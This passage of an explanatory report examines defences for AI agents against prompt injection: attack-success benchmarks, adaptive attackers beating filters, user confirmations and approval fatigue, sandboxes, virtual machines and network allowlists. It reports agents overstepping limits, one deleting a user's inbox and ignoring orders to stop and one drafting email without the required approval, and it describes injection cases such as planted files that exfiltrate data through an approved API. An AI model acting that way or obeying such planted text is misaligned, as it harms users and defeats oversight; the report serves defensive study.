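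The July version of the benchmark also provides an outside check on OpenAI's training with GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 improved greatly against GPT-Red's own attacks but barely improved against Gray Swan's. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Training against GPT-Red evidently did little to protect the model from attacks that people had devised in a competition.

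A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. In July, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure had risen to 4.8%. The figure for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% in July (as reported by The Decoder) to 6.5%. The handovers to older models were also new in September, but Anthropic found that they didn't make the models less robust on this benchmark, so the newer attacks and scenarios probably account for most of the rise.

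Of the three surfaces tested, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in desktop control. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in desktop control, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. Coding looks far worse than desktop control in the first table because the coding test there used a much stronger attacker.

### What a stronger attacker changes

That attacker is a new version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool for finding injections. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the old one.

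| Model, with thinking | Old attacker, no safeguards | New attacker, no safeguards | Old attacker, probes on | New attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

These are rates per attempt. In the old results, attacks on Opus 5 almost always failed, but a better attacker succeeded in nine attempts out of ten against the same model on the same tasks. Without probes, Opus 5 went from clearly safer than Fable 5.1 to clearly less safe. Probes still helped, but even with them the new attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

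Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't expect such rates in practice. The attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

An attacker can't rehearse on the victim's inbox or know what the victim will ask the agent to do. But anyone can open an account for a public product, practise there against a mock inbox and send the victim only the finished attack. The victim would then see one attempt, because the failed ones happened in the attacker's own account.

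The same thing has happened to other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using gradient descent (improving an attack in small calculated steps), reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

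The paper predates Anthropic's current models and auto mode, so its rates don't apply to them. Its criticism of the testing method is still relevant, and Anthropic cites the paper in both cards as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks. However, Anthropic hasn't published a comparable result for a browser or desktop agent facing the new version of Shade, so it's unclear whether the 0.07% desktop rate will hold up or prove as fragile as the old coding rates.

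### Is injection in the browser nearly solved?

After the July results, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser. The test's design gives this claim some support. Professional attackers wrote the injections, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, whereas a real agent might never open the page containing it. Anthropic had also kept these environments out of its training data. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, so the result didn't depend on human judgment. Under those conditions, with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, and only one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8. Without auto mode, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded almost a third of the time.

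The September successes without safeguards were also fairly harmless. Anthropic checked them by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios.

If the 110 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the true share that could succeed might still be as high as 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level, despite the zero successes. At that rate, 110 scenarios would produce no successes one time in twenty. Making ten attempts at each scenario doesn't lower this limit much, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic selected the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, so the true share could be higher than 2.7%.

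A more serious problem is that the attacks were first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused on the newer ones. Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive in July, but dropped that word in September, when it explained where the attacks came from. The attackers had no chance to study auto mode, see which layer had caught them and try again. An attack now has to get past both the probes and the action classifier, which is certainly harder than fooling the model alone, but no one has measured how much harder it is for an attacker who works on both at once.

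Anthropic's tests also measure only how often an attacker can make the model follow a planted instruction. An agent could score perfectly and still press the fake blog button from Microsoft's study or buy the wrong kettle because of a false review.

Neither card accompanies these rates with a figure for how often the probes or auto mode interrupt legitimate work. A filter can reach zero successful attacks just by blocking a great deal, including harmless steps like those AgentSentinel stopped. Without that figure for auto mode, a company can't tell how much blocking every attack would disrupt its staff's work.

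Even a low success rate can also produce many victims when a consumer product has many users. If an attack worked on one agent in a thousand and a million agents read it, about a thousand users would be victims. That rate would be much lower than the rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but the scam would still be profitable.

The results show only that recycled attacks, including good ones, now almost always fail against Anthropic's protected browser agents, which is a narrower claim than The Decoder's. We can't tell from these results how those agents would fare against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and the coding tests give good reason to worry about that. We also can't infer much about browser agents from other companies, whose models did considerably worse on Gray Swan's benchmark.

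Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1, and the improvement seems to be continuing. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

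According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), an article on a small technology blog, identifies the weak spot as text that staff paste in themselves. The attack in Anthropic's internal exercise also came in text that staff pasted in.

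## Can the user be the last check?

Filters miss some attacks, so many products also ask the user before the agent takes an important action. In the inbox attack, a dialog that showed the resignation letter and asked whether to send it would probably work, because few users would say yes. In less obvious cases, this check depends heavily on whether the product asks at the right moment and whether the user still reads the questions after dozens of them.

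### When the agent asks

Under the strictest arrangement, the user must approve every action that could change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could originally read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Under a lighter one, the agent asks only before consequential actions. OpenAI designed the agent in Atlas to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and told users to check each request.

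A product can also let the user watch the agent work. Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as requiring the user's active supervision. Alternatively, the agent can leave the last step to the user. On a payment page, Chrome's agent can stop and show a "Take over task" button, and the user then completes the purchase by hand.

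The person who answers an agent's questions can be someone other than the person who set the task. Microsoft's documentation describes a setting that sends a computer-use agent's questions to a supervisor the company has named in advance.

### Chrome's three confirmations

Parker lists three situations in which Chrome's agent asks first, and they differ in what triggers the question.

| What the agent is about to do | What triggers the question | Deterministic? |
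|---|---|---|
| Open a sensitive site, such as a bank or a site with medical information | A fixed list of sites | Yes |
| Sign in with a saved password | A request to Chrome's password manager, which keeps the passwords away from the model | Probably, though Parker doesn't say |
| Buy something, send a message or do something similarly consequential | A model's judgement | No |

Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for the last group, which includes the resignation letter. The user is already signed in to the mail account, so Chrome has no password to release, and Parker doesn't mention webmail among the sensitive sites. The pause therefore depends on a model recognising that pressing the button sends a message. If the agent makes that judgement, the planted email may have distorted it too.

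A confirmation requirement is weaker still when it exists only as an instruction to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Products may also ask less often than their settings suggest. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting on "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser for which the researchers found no permission settings. It opened Gmail there without approval, although ChatGPT needed approval to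 open Gmail elsewhere. Either product may have changed since.

Michael and Roesner class a prompt to the user as deterministic enforcement. That is fair for the software, which can hold an action until the user answers. But the answer comes from a person, and people sometimes miss things, just as classifiers do.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. But Anthropic concluded that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and says this approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

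Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, sometimes because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session.

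Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often mid-task. They largely rely on stopping the agent when needed instead of approving each action beforehand. This only works for people who are skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, and Anthropic expects noticing to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

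Anthropic's first remedy was to show users fewer approval prompts. It added a sandbox to Claude Code that limits what commands can reach, so most of them can run without approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who grow more likely to approve with every prompt, and found that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

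In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirmations partway through a task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred them. Presumably, correcting an agent early is quicker than redoing the whole task.

### Who can judge a command?

A permission prompt is useful only to someone who understands what it would allow. Anthropic could launch Claude Code with prompts because its typical user is a developer, who reads shell commands and knows that "rm -rf" deletes a folder and everything in it. The typical user of Claude Cowork is an office worker. Anthropic's example of a command such a person shouldn't have to judge is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in .tmp from the current folder and its subfolders. Someone who can't read the command can't tell whether it removes junk files or destroys work, so Anthropic gave Cowork fixed boundaries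 instead.

Developers can also miss the risk in what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The equivalent for a click would be only a pair of coordinates.

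One way to improve the prompt is to describe the action's effect in plain words, including the recipient or the amount. Yan tested prompts of this kind in August 2026 on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, while the other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

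One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on the actions an AI reviewer passed to them, which included all seven unrequested actions. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action |
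|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who saw every action paid some attention to the prompts, approving 94% of the required actions and 40% of the others. But 40% is a high miss rate when the prompts are in plain language and the user is new to the system. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter, even though the reviewer had flagged every action that deserved a refusal. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue over weeks of use.

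The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mostly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. It isn't clear why. The strictest people had blocked some actions in advance, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate is still 54% if every action that never reached a prompt counts as a refusal. Yan also recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

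### Can people spot a trap on the screen?

Yan's participants read honest descriptions of what the agent was about to do, but a user who looks at the screen itself may see content an attacker designed. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, studied fine-print injections, which hide a malicious instruction in text that people rarely read. On versions of real websites, including airline and health sites, a privacy policy popped up before the task was finished. It contained the instruction and wording that made collecting unrelated personal data sound legitimate.

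The researchers added six kinds of manipulation to each of 39 tasks, which gave 234 pages. They recruited 39 people, who each did six tasks as a fictional person with invented data and were explicitly told to avoid privacy violations. All but one accepted the malicious policy, and 35 of the 39 (89.7%) also entered sensitive information that the task didn't call for. Twenty-nine of them filled in an extra form field that asked for something like a credit score.

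The six agents in the study fell for the fine print between 18% and 74% of the time, but an agent counted as fooled only if it carried out the hidden instruction, which is a different standard from the one used for people. Operator had the lowest rate, but it completed fewer than half of those tasks. For another trick, a paid subscription switched on by default, the paper gives the human failure rate as 35.9% in the text and 76.9% in a table, so it doesn't establish whether people handle that trick better than agents do.

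These participants did the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent. A supervisor has less to do and might read more carefully, or might have even less reason to read a privacy policy that the agent is already handling.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people doing tasks themselves with people supervising an agent. The tasks contained dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others, which they could pause or reject. According to the paper's table, people avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often as supervisors (14 according to the text), four equally often and two less often. Avoidance of harmful default settings, for instance, rose from 33% to 80%.

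Supervisors did better mainly because they quickly ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, whether or not they had noticed the trap. They reported noticing fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, since they tended to look only where the agent was looking. One participant said of the products the agent hadn't picked, "I did not even see other ones." The individual percentages are rough because there were only about 11 people per pattern in each role. The participants also had nothing else to do for an hour, so they were probably more vigilant than someone who has handed over a chore to do something else.

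A log doesn't solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent lists its steps and takes regular screenshots. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In another task, working out the savings from an aquarium pass, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a better display, which helped people find errors faster. But their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

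*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent. They were often very sure of work that contained hidden defects.

Reviewing the plan before the agent starts seems to help more. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stepping in once such an action was visible.

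### What a confirmation catches

A confirmation works best when the action is clearly out of place and the dialog shows its effect. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for either action, but the phone call looked helpful.

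Users will therefore tend to approve an attack that looks like part of the job. Someone who asked for the best-reviewed kettle will approve the one that the fake review recommended. In Microsoft's test with the hidden payment form, a user asked to approve a click on "Enter the blog" would have had no reason to refuse unless the dialog also showed the payment.

Other harms go unnoticed because no single step prompts the agent to ask the user. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the attacker split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers limited the total, and never after that. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also notes that a user who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step, and that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the user.

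Sometimes the attacker has already deceived the person who would be asked for permission. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, any such request would have gone to the employee who had just pasted in the attack.

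## What do virtual machines and network rules guarantee, and what gets through?

A virtual machine keeps a hijacked agent away from files the user hasn't shared with it, and a network rule stops it from contacting addresses that aren't on an approved list. Both work regardless of how the model interprets an attack or who pasted it in, as long as the software that enforces them has no flaw. But neither controls what the agent does with the files and addresses it is allowed to use. Anthropic says data left by a permitted route in two of the incidents it learned most from.

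### The parts of an isolated environment

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. Isolation methods differ mainly in what separates the agent's programs from the kernel of the machine they run on.

A process sandbox is the lightest method. The agent's programs run directly on the user's system, but the operating system blocks some of their actions, such as writing outside a particular folder. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. Both add little delay, and the agent can still use the tools the developer has installed.

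A container gives programs their own view of the file system and of what else is running. Containers usually share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the rest of the machine. Anthropic reduces this risk with gVisor, software that handles most of the programs' requests itself instead of passing them to the kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes full control of that kernel controls only a simulated computer, which the hypervisor separates from the real one. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly. Micro-VMs are stripped-down virtual machines that use less memory and start faster, and Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends them for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. Any of these barriers may have flaws that let a program escape, and Microsoft points to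 research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape them.

An agent in an empty virtual machine couldn't do much work, so the user has to share something with it. Mounting a folder makes it appear inside the virtual machine while the files stay on the user's disk. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Companies can restrict which folders their staff mount.

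A shared folder can expose private files outside it if it contains a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to a file elsewhere on the disk. To prevent this, the software must follow the link before checking whether the file is in the shared folder. If it checks first, the link passes because the link itself is inside the folder.

Cowork keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the virtual machine, in the keychain, which is the operating system's password store. It gives the virtual machine a token that has limited rights and lasts for one session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own credentials.

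The remaining part is the egress allowlist, the list of network destinations the environment may contact. A proxy, a program that forwards network traffic, refuses connections to any other destination. A hijacked agent may still read a confidential file in the shared folder, but it can't send the file to a server that isn't on the list.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these parts differently in its three main products. The table describes Cowork's original design.

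| Product | What a hijacked agent could damage | Main cost | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai: temporary container | A container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | Nothing |
| Claude Code: sandbox on the developer's machine | The project folder | Little delay, but some prompts remain | Understand shell commands |
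| Claude Cowork: virtual machine | The shared folder | Starting a full virtual machine | Choose which folder to share |

The claude.ai container runs code that Claude writes during a chat. Of the three environments, it allows the least damage if something goes wrong, but it also limits Claude the most. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and keeping customers' sessions apart.

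A coding agent needs the developer's files and tools. Claude Code's sandbox lets it write only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic describes the project folder as the blast radius, which is right for damage to files, but the agent can also read files elsewhere on the disk unless the developer blocks those folders. Without those blocks, the network rule is the main thing preventing a hijacked agent from sending out private files. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt targeted such a file, which held the employee's cloud credentials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, either by blocking the upload or by keeping the file out of reach.

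Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. The sandbox's rules are deterministic, but a process outside the sandbox decides whether they apply to each command, and that decision isn't always deterministic. A persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get the process to run a command without the sandbox.

Some attacks ran before the boundary was in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran before Claude Code had asked for the user's consent. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the project to review it. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

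In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. Two of the design's six isolation mechanisms worked from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would have held even if the agent had gained full control inside.

### Why Anthropic moved the agent loop

Cowork's agent loop, the program that carries out the model's actions, originally ran inside the virtual machine. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude could still respond if the virtual machine crashed.

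Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is true of the code, but in the later design the application's permission system governs the agent's other actions, so a component outside the virtual machine can again grant access.

The permission system may well be sound, but attackers have had much less time to test it than to test hypervisors. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution, because across its products the standard components held and the flaws appeared in the software Anthropic had written around them.

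Anthropic also moved local connectors, which are programs that link the agent to other tools on the user's computer or elsewhere, out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some could not run there at all because they had to work with a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats local connectors like any other software a user installs, and lets companies decide which ones to allow.

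Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of the research, find that many recent designs separate an agent's "brain" from its "hands", so that other software can check a decision before it takes effect. Cowork's later design fits this pattern, but its virtual machine contains only the part of the agent that runs code. The part that clicks works outside it, in the user's real applications. The virtual machine therefore limits the damage from a faulty script that renames files, but not from a click in the user's mail program.

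### Microsoft's separate workspace in Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced the agent workspace, which gives an agent its own Windows account and desktop. The agent can work at the same time as the user and sees little of what the user is doing. Microsoft promised to build the workspace on security boundaries covered by its usual policy, under which it treats a way through them as a vulnerability to fix.

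According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent's workspace runs in a separate Windows session, as if a second person were logged in to the same computer. For common tasks, this takes less memory and processing power than a full virtual machine. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

An agent in the workspace can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A preview version from December 2025 lets the user choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent, but the choice covers all six folders together. For many people, these folders hold nearly all their personal files, so an agent with access could do much more damage than one limited to Cowork's single chosen folder. Agents in the workspace can also open any application installed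 for all users.

The workspace was still an experimental preview when Microsoft last updated that guide, in December 2025. Microsoft's announcements since then have centred on a broader system called Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. Developers write a policy that lists what an agent may use, and Windows enforces it with a barrier suited to the job. In June 2026, Microsoft described this range of barriers:

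| Barrier | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Limits on the files and network addresses a program can reach | Coding agents that must respond quickly | Early preview |
| Session isolation | A separate account, desktop, clipboard and set of input devices | Long tasks that run beside the user's own work | Early preview, without interactive sessions |
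| Micro-VM | A hypervisor and a small operating system | Sensitive data or untrusted code | Planned |
| Cloud PC | A separate machine in Microsoft's cloud | Groups of agents that a company manages centrally | Generally available |

Session isolation is the option closest to the agent workspace, and it would help most with agents that operate a screen. Because the agent has its own desktop and clipboard, it can't type into the user's windows or read the user's clipboard. Microsoft says the separation also makes it harder to deceive the agent or user with a fake interface. But the first release supported only non-interactive sessions, which suit programs that run in the background without a screen.

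MXC became generally available in October, but the tools that let companies manage its process containers centrally were still to come (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent needs to read the live server's configuration, and it may decide that changing it is the quickest way to finish. The policy lets the agent read the configuration file but not change it, and the agent can't edit the policy.

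It's less clear how well MXC would withstand a deliberate attack. During the preview, Microsoft listed controls for the clipboard, the display and access to the graphical interface, but filtering by network address didn't yet work on Windows. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an entry by dsebastien on a personal website, reports that the documentation also warned users not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. dsebastien later noted that Microsoft had removed the warning on October 6, but the entry still recommends treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. An independent test would be better evidence of MXC's resistance to attack than the warning's removal.

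Microsoft sells Windows 365 for Agents, which gives AI agents separate cloud PCs on which to operate Windows applications. Microsoft argues that a hijacked agent can damage only a disposable computer. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced two additions that make agents more useful but weaken this argument. One, in preview, lets agents reach applications on a company's own network, so a hijacked agent can do damage beyond the cloud PC. The other, in private preview, provides cloud PCs that persist from one task to the next, so they can keep whatever an attacker left on them.

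### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode gives up much more usefulness for protection. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI extended it from organisations to personal accounts in June.

The setting limits or turns off most of the features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live web access, images in responses, live connectors and file downloads. It also turns off agent mode. OpenAI turns a feature off when it can't give a strong deterministic guarantee that data will stay safe.

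When browsing in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of pages within OpenAI's network. If a malicious page contains an instruction to open a link with private data in the address, the attacker's server never receives a request. Images can leak data in the same way, because displaying one usually sends a request to a web address.

Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent prompt injection. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that malicious instructions in a saved page or an uploaded PDF can still influence the model. ChatGPT might then recommend the wrong kettle or leave an important clause out of a contract summary, and Lockdown Mode wouldn't detect the error.

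OpenAI says that data may still leak in Lockdown Mode through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques. Company administrators can choose which apps stay available and which actions each app may perform. Each restriction is deterministic, but data could still leak through any route that the restrictions don't cover.

### The inbox attack under each design

If the user in the inbox attack had used Cowork's original design and shared only a folder, the agent couldn't have opened the mailbox. It would never have seen the planted email, but it also couldn't have set up the out-of-office reply. To have the agent set up the reply, the user has to connect the mail account. The agent can then read the planted email and send the resignation letter through a connection the user approved.

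The virtual machine would still stop the agent from carrying out some other instructions a planted email might contain. The agent couldn't search the laptop for saved passwords or delete the family photos, because those files aren't in the shared folder.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT has no agent that could operate the mailbox. The user could still paste in emails and ask for a draft reply, and the planted email might corrupt the draft. But ChatGPT couldn't send the reply, so the user would have a chance to notice that it was a resignation instead of an out-of-office message.

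In a company, the result would depend on what the administrator allowed. If a mail app remained available but could only read messages, the letter couldn't go out, but if the app could also send them, the attack could work much as before.

### Damage inside the shared folder

A hijacked agent can delete the files in a shared folder, scramble them or change a few figures in a budget without breaking any rule. In the no-delete mode, it can presumably still replace a file's contents with nonsense. Read-only access prevents all of this damage, but the agent then has to save its work somewhere else. A user can also limit the damage by sharing a copy of the files, or a folder that contains only what the task needs.

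Small changes to files may be worse than deletion, because people notice missing files sooner than altered ones. The user also opens the agent's output on the real computer, where the virtual machine offers no protection. If a hijacked agent has added a malicious macro (a small program embedded in a document) to a spreadsheet, the macro runs on that computer once the user opens the file and allows it to.

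Shared files also outlast the session, so deleting the virtual machine after an attack would not be enough, since the planted text could still be on the user's disk. Anthropic warns that an injection hidden in a mounted folder or in the agent's memory can reach the agent each time it starts. Cowork's original design also mounted the .claude folder, which holds settings. Anthropic expects products will increasingly need to scan such material at the start of each session.

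### Why an approved address is more than a destination

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so api.anthropic.com was on its allowlist. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

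The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed, but Anthropic had mistakenly thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as permission to use the capabilities available at that address. The address in this case accepts both questions for the model and files for storage, from any customer with a valid key. A proxy that checks only the address can't distinguish the product's own requests from an upload to a stranger's account, so it must allow both or block both.

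Many other useful addresses have the same problem. A developer might allow a code-hosting site so that the agent can download software libraries, but the site also accepts uploads. A webmail address lets the agent read the user's mail but also send messages to anyone. An allowlist's length is therefore a poor guide to its safety, since a hundred sites that only publish reference pages may be less dangerous than a single file-sharing service.

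The original rule checked only where a request was going. Anthropic fixed the leak by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that lets a request through to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. A request with an attacker's key therefore fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

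The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's. This location presumably makes the proxy easier to tamper with if the code it checks ever takes full control of the virtual machine.

The fix also depends on Anthropic running both the product and the service, because Anthropic issues the token and so knows which one to expect. A company that allows another firm's website may not be able to restrict the agent to one account there. The check wouldn't help against the inbox attack either, because the agent sends the resignation letter from the right account with the right credentials.

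Another way to narrow an allowlist entry is to limit the kinds of request the agent can make. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, developers can choose which domains the agent may contact and which HTTP methods it may use, such as those for fetching a page or submitting data. A fetch-only rule would block ordinary uploads, but the agent could still open a link with private data in its address. An attacker who can read the requests that reach an approved site would then see that data.

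### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their staff's computers to monitor programs, files and network connections for signs of an intrusion. When businesses evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked the security software, so everything the agent did appeared as the activity of one opaque process.

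Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. It also says that when an injection gets an agent to send out data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Administrators would need some other reason to suspect a problem.

AgentSentinel, the research monitor that watches system events, would have the same problem. Probes in the host's kernel couldn't follow individual programs inside a virtual machine, so the probes would have to run in the virtual machine's own kernel, where an agent that gained full control could switch them off.

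Session isolation, a lighter barrier, avoids some of this. The agent runs on the same copy of Windows as the user, so security software should be able to monitor it, and Windows records its actions under a separate identity. In Microsoft's test with the hidden payment form, the logs looked the same as if the user had clicked. A separate Windows account would distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's in the computer's own logs, but to the payment site, they would still appear to come from the logged-in customer.

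## Why does a sandbox not protect the accounts an agent is logged in to?

Most people's email, bank accounts and work documents are on servers that other companies run, so a sandbox around the agent doesn't protect them. When the user logs in to a mail site, for example, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with each request. The server treats any request with that cookie as the user's own, even if a hijacked agent sent it from a virtual machine it can't escape.

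The agent in Atlas, OpenAI's former browser, couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. These limits all protect the computer, but Atlas warned users before agent mode that attackers might still "take actions as you on logged in sites" (quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser*, 2025).

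### The rule that keeps websites apart

Suppose a user has a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in another. Both pages can run scripts, which are small programs that the browser downloads from the site. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's script from reading or changing anything on the bank's page and from taking the bank's cookies. It still applies if the attacker's page displays the bank's page within itself, in a frame. The policy dates from 1995 and is the main reason people can open an unfamiliar website without putting their other accounts at risk.

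Two URLs have the same origin only if they have the same scheme, host and port. The http and https versions of a site are therefore different origins, and so are www.example.com and example.com.

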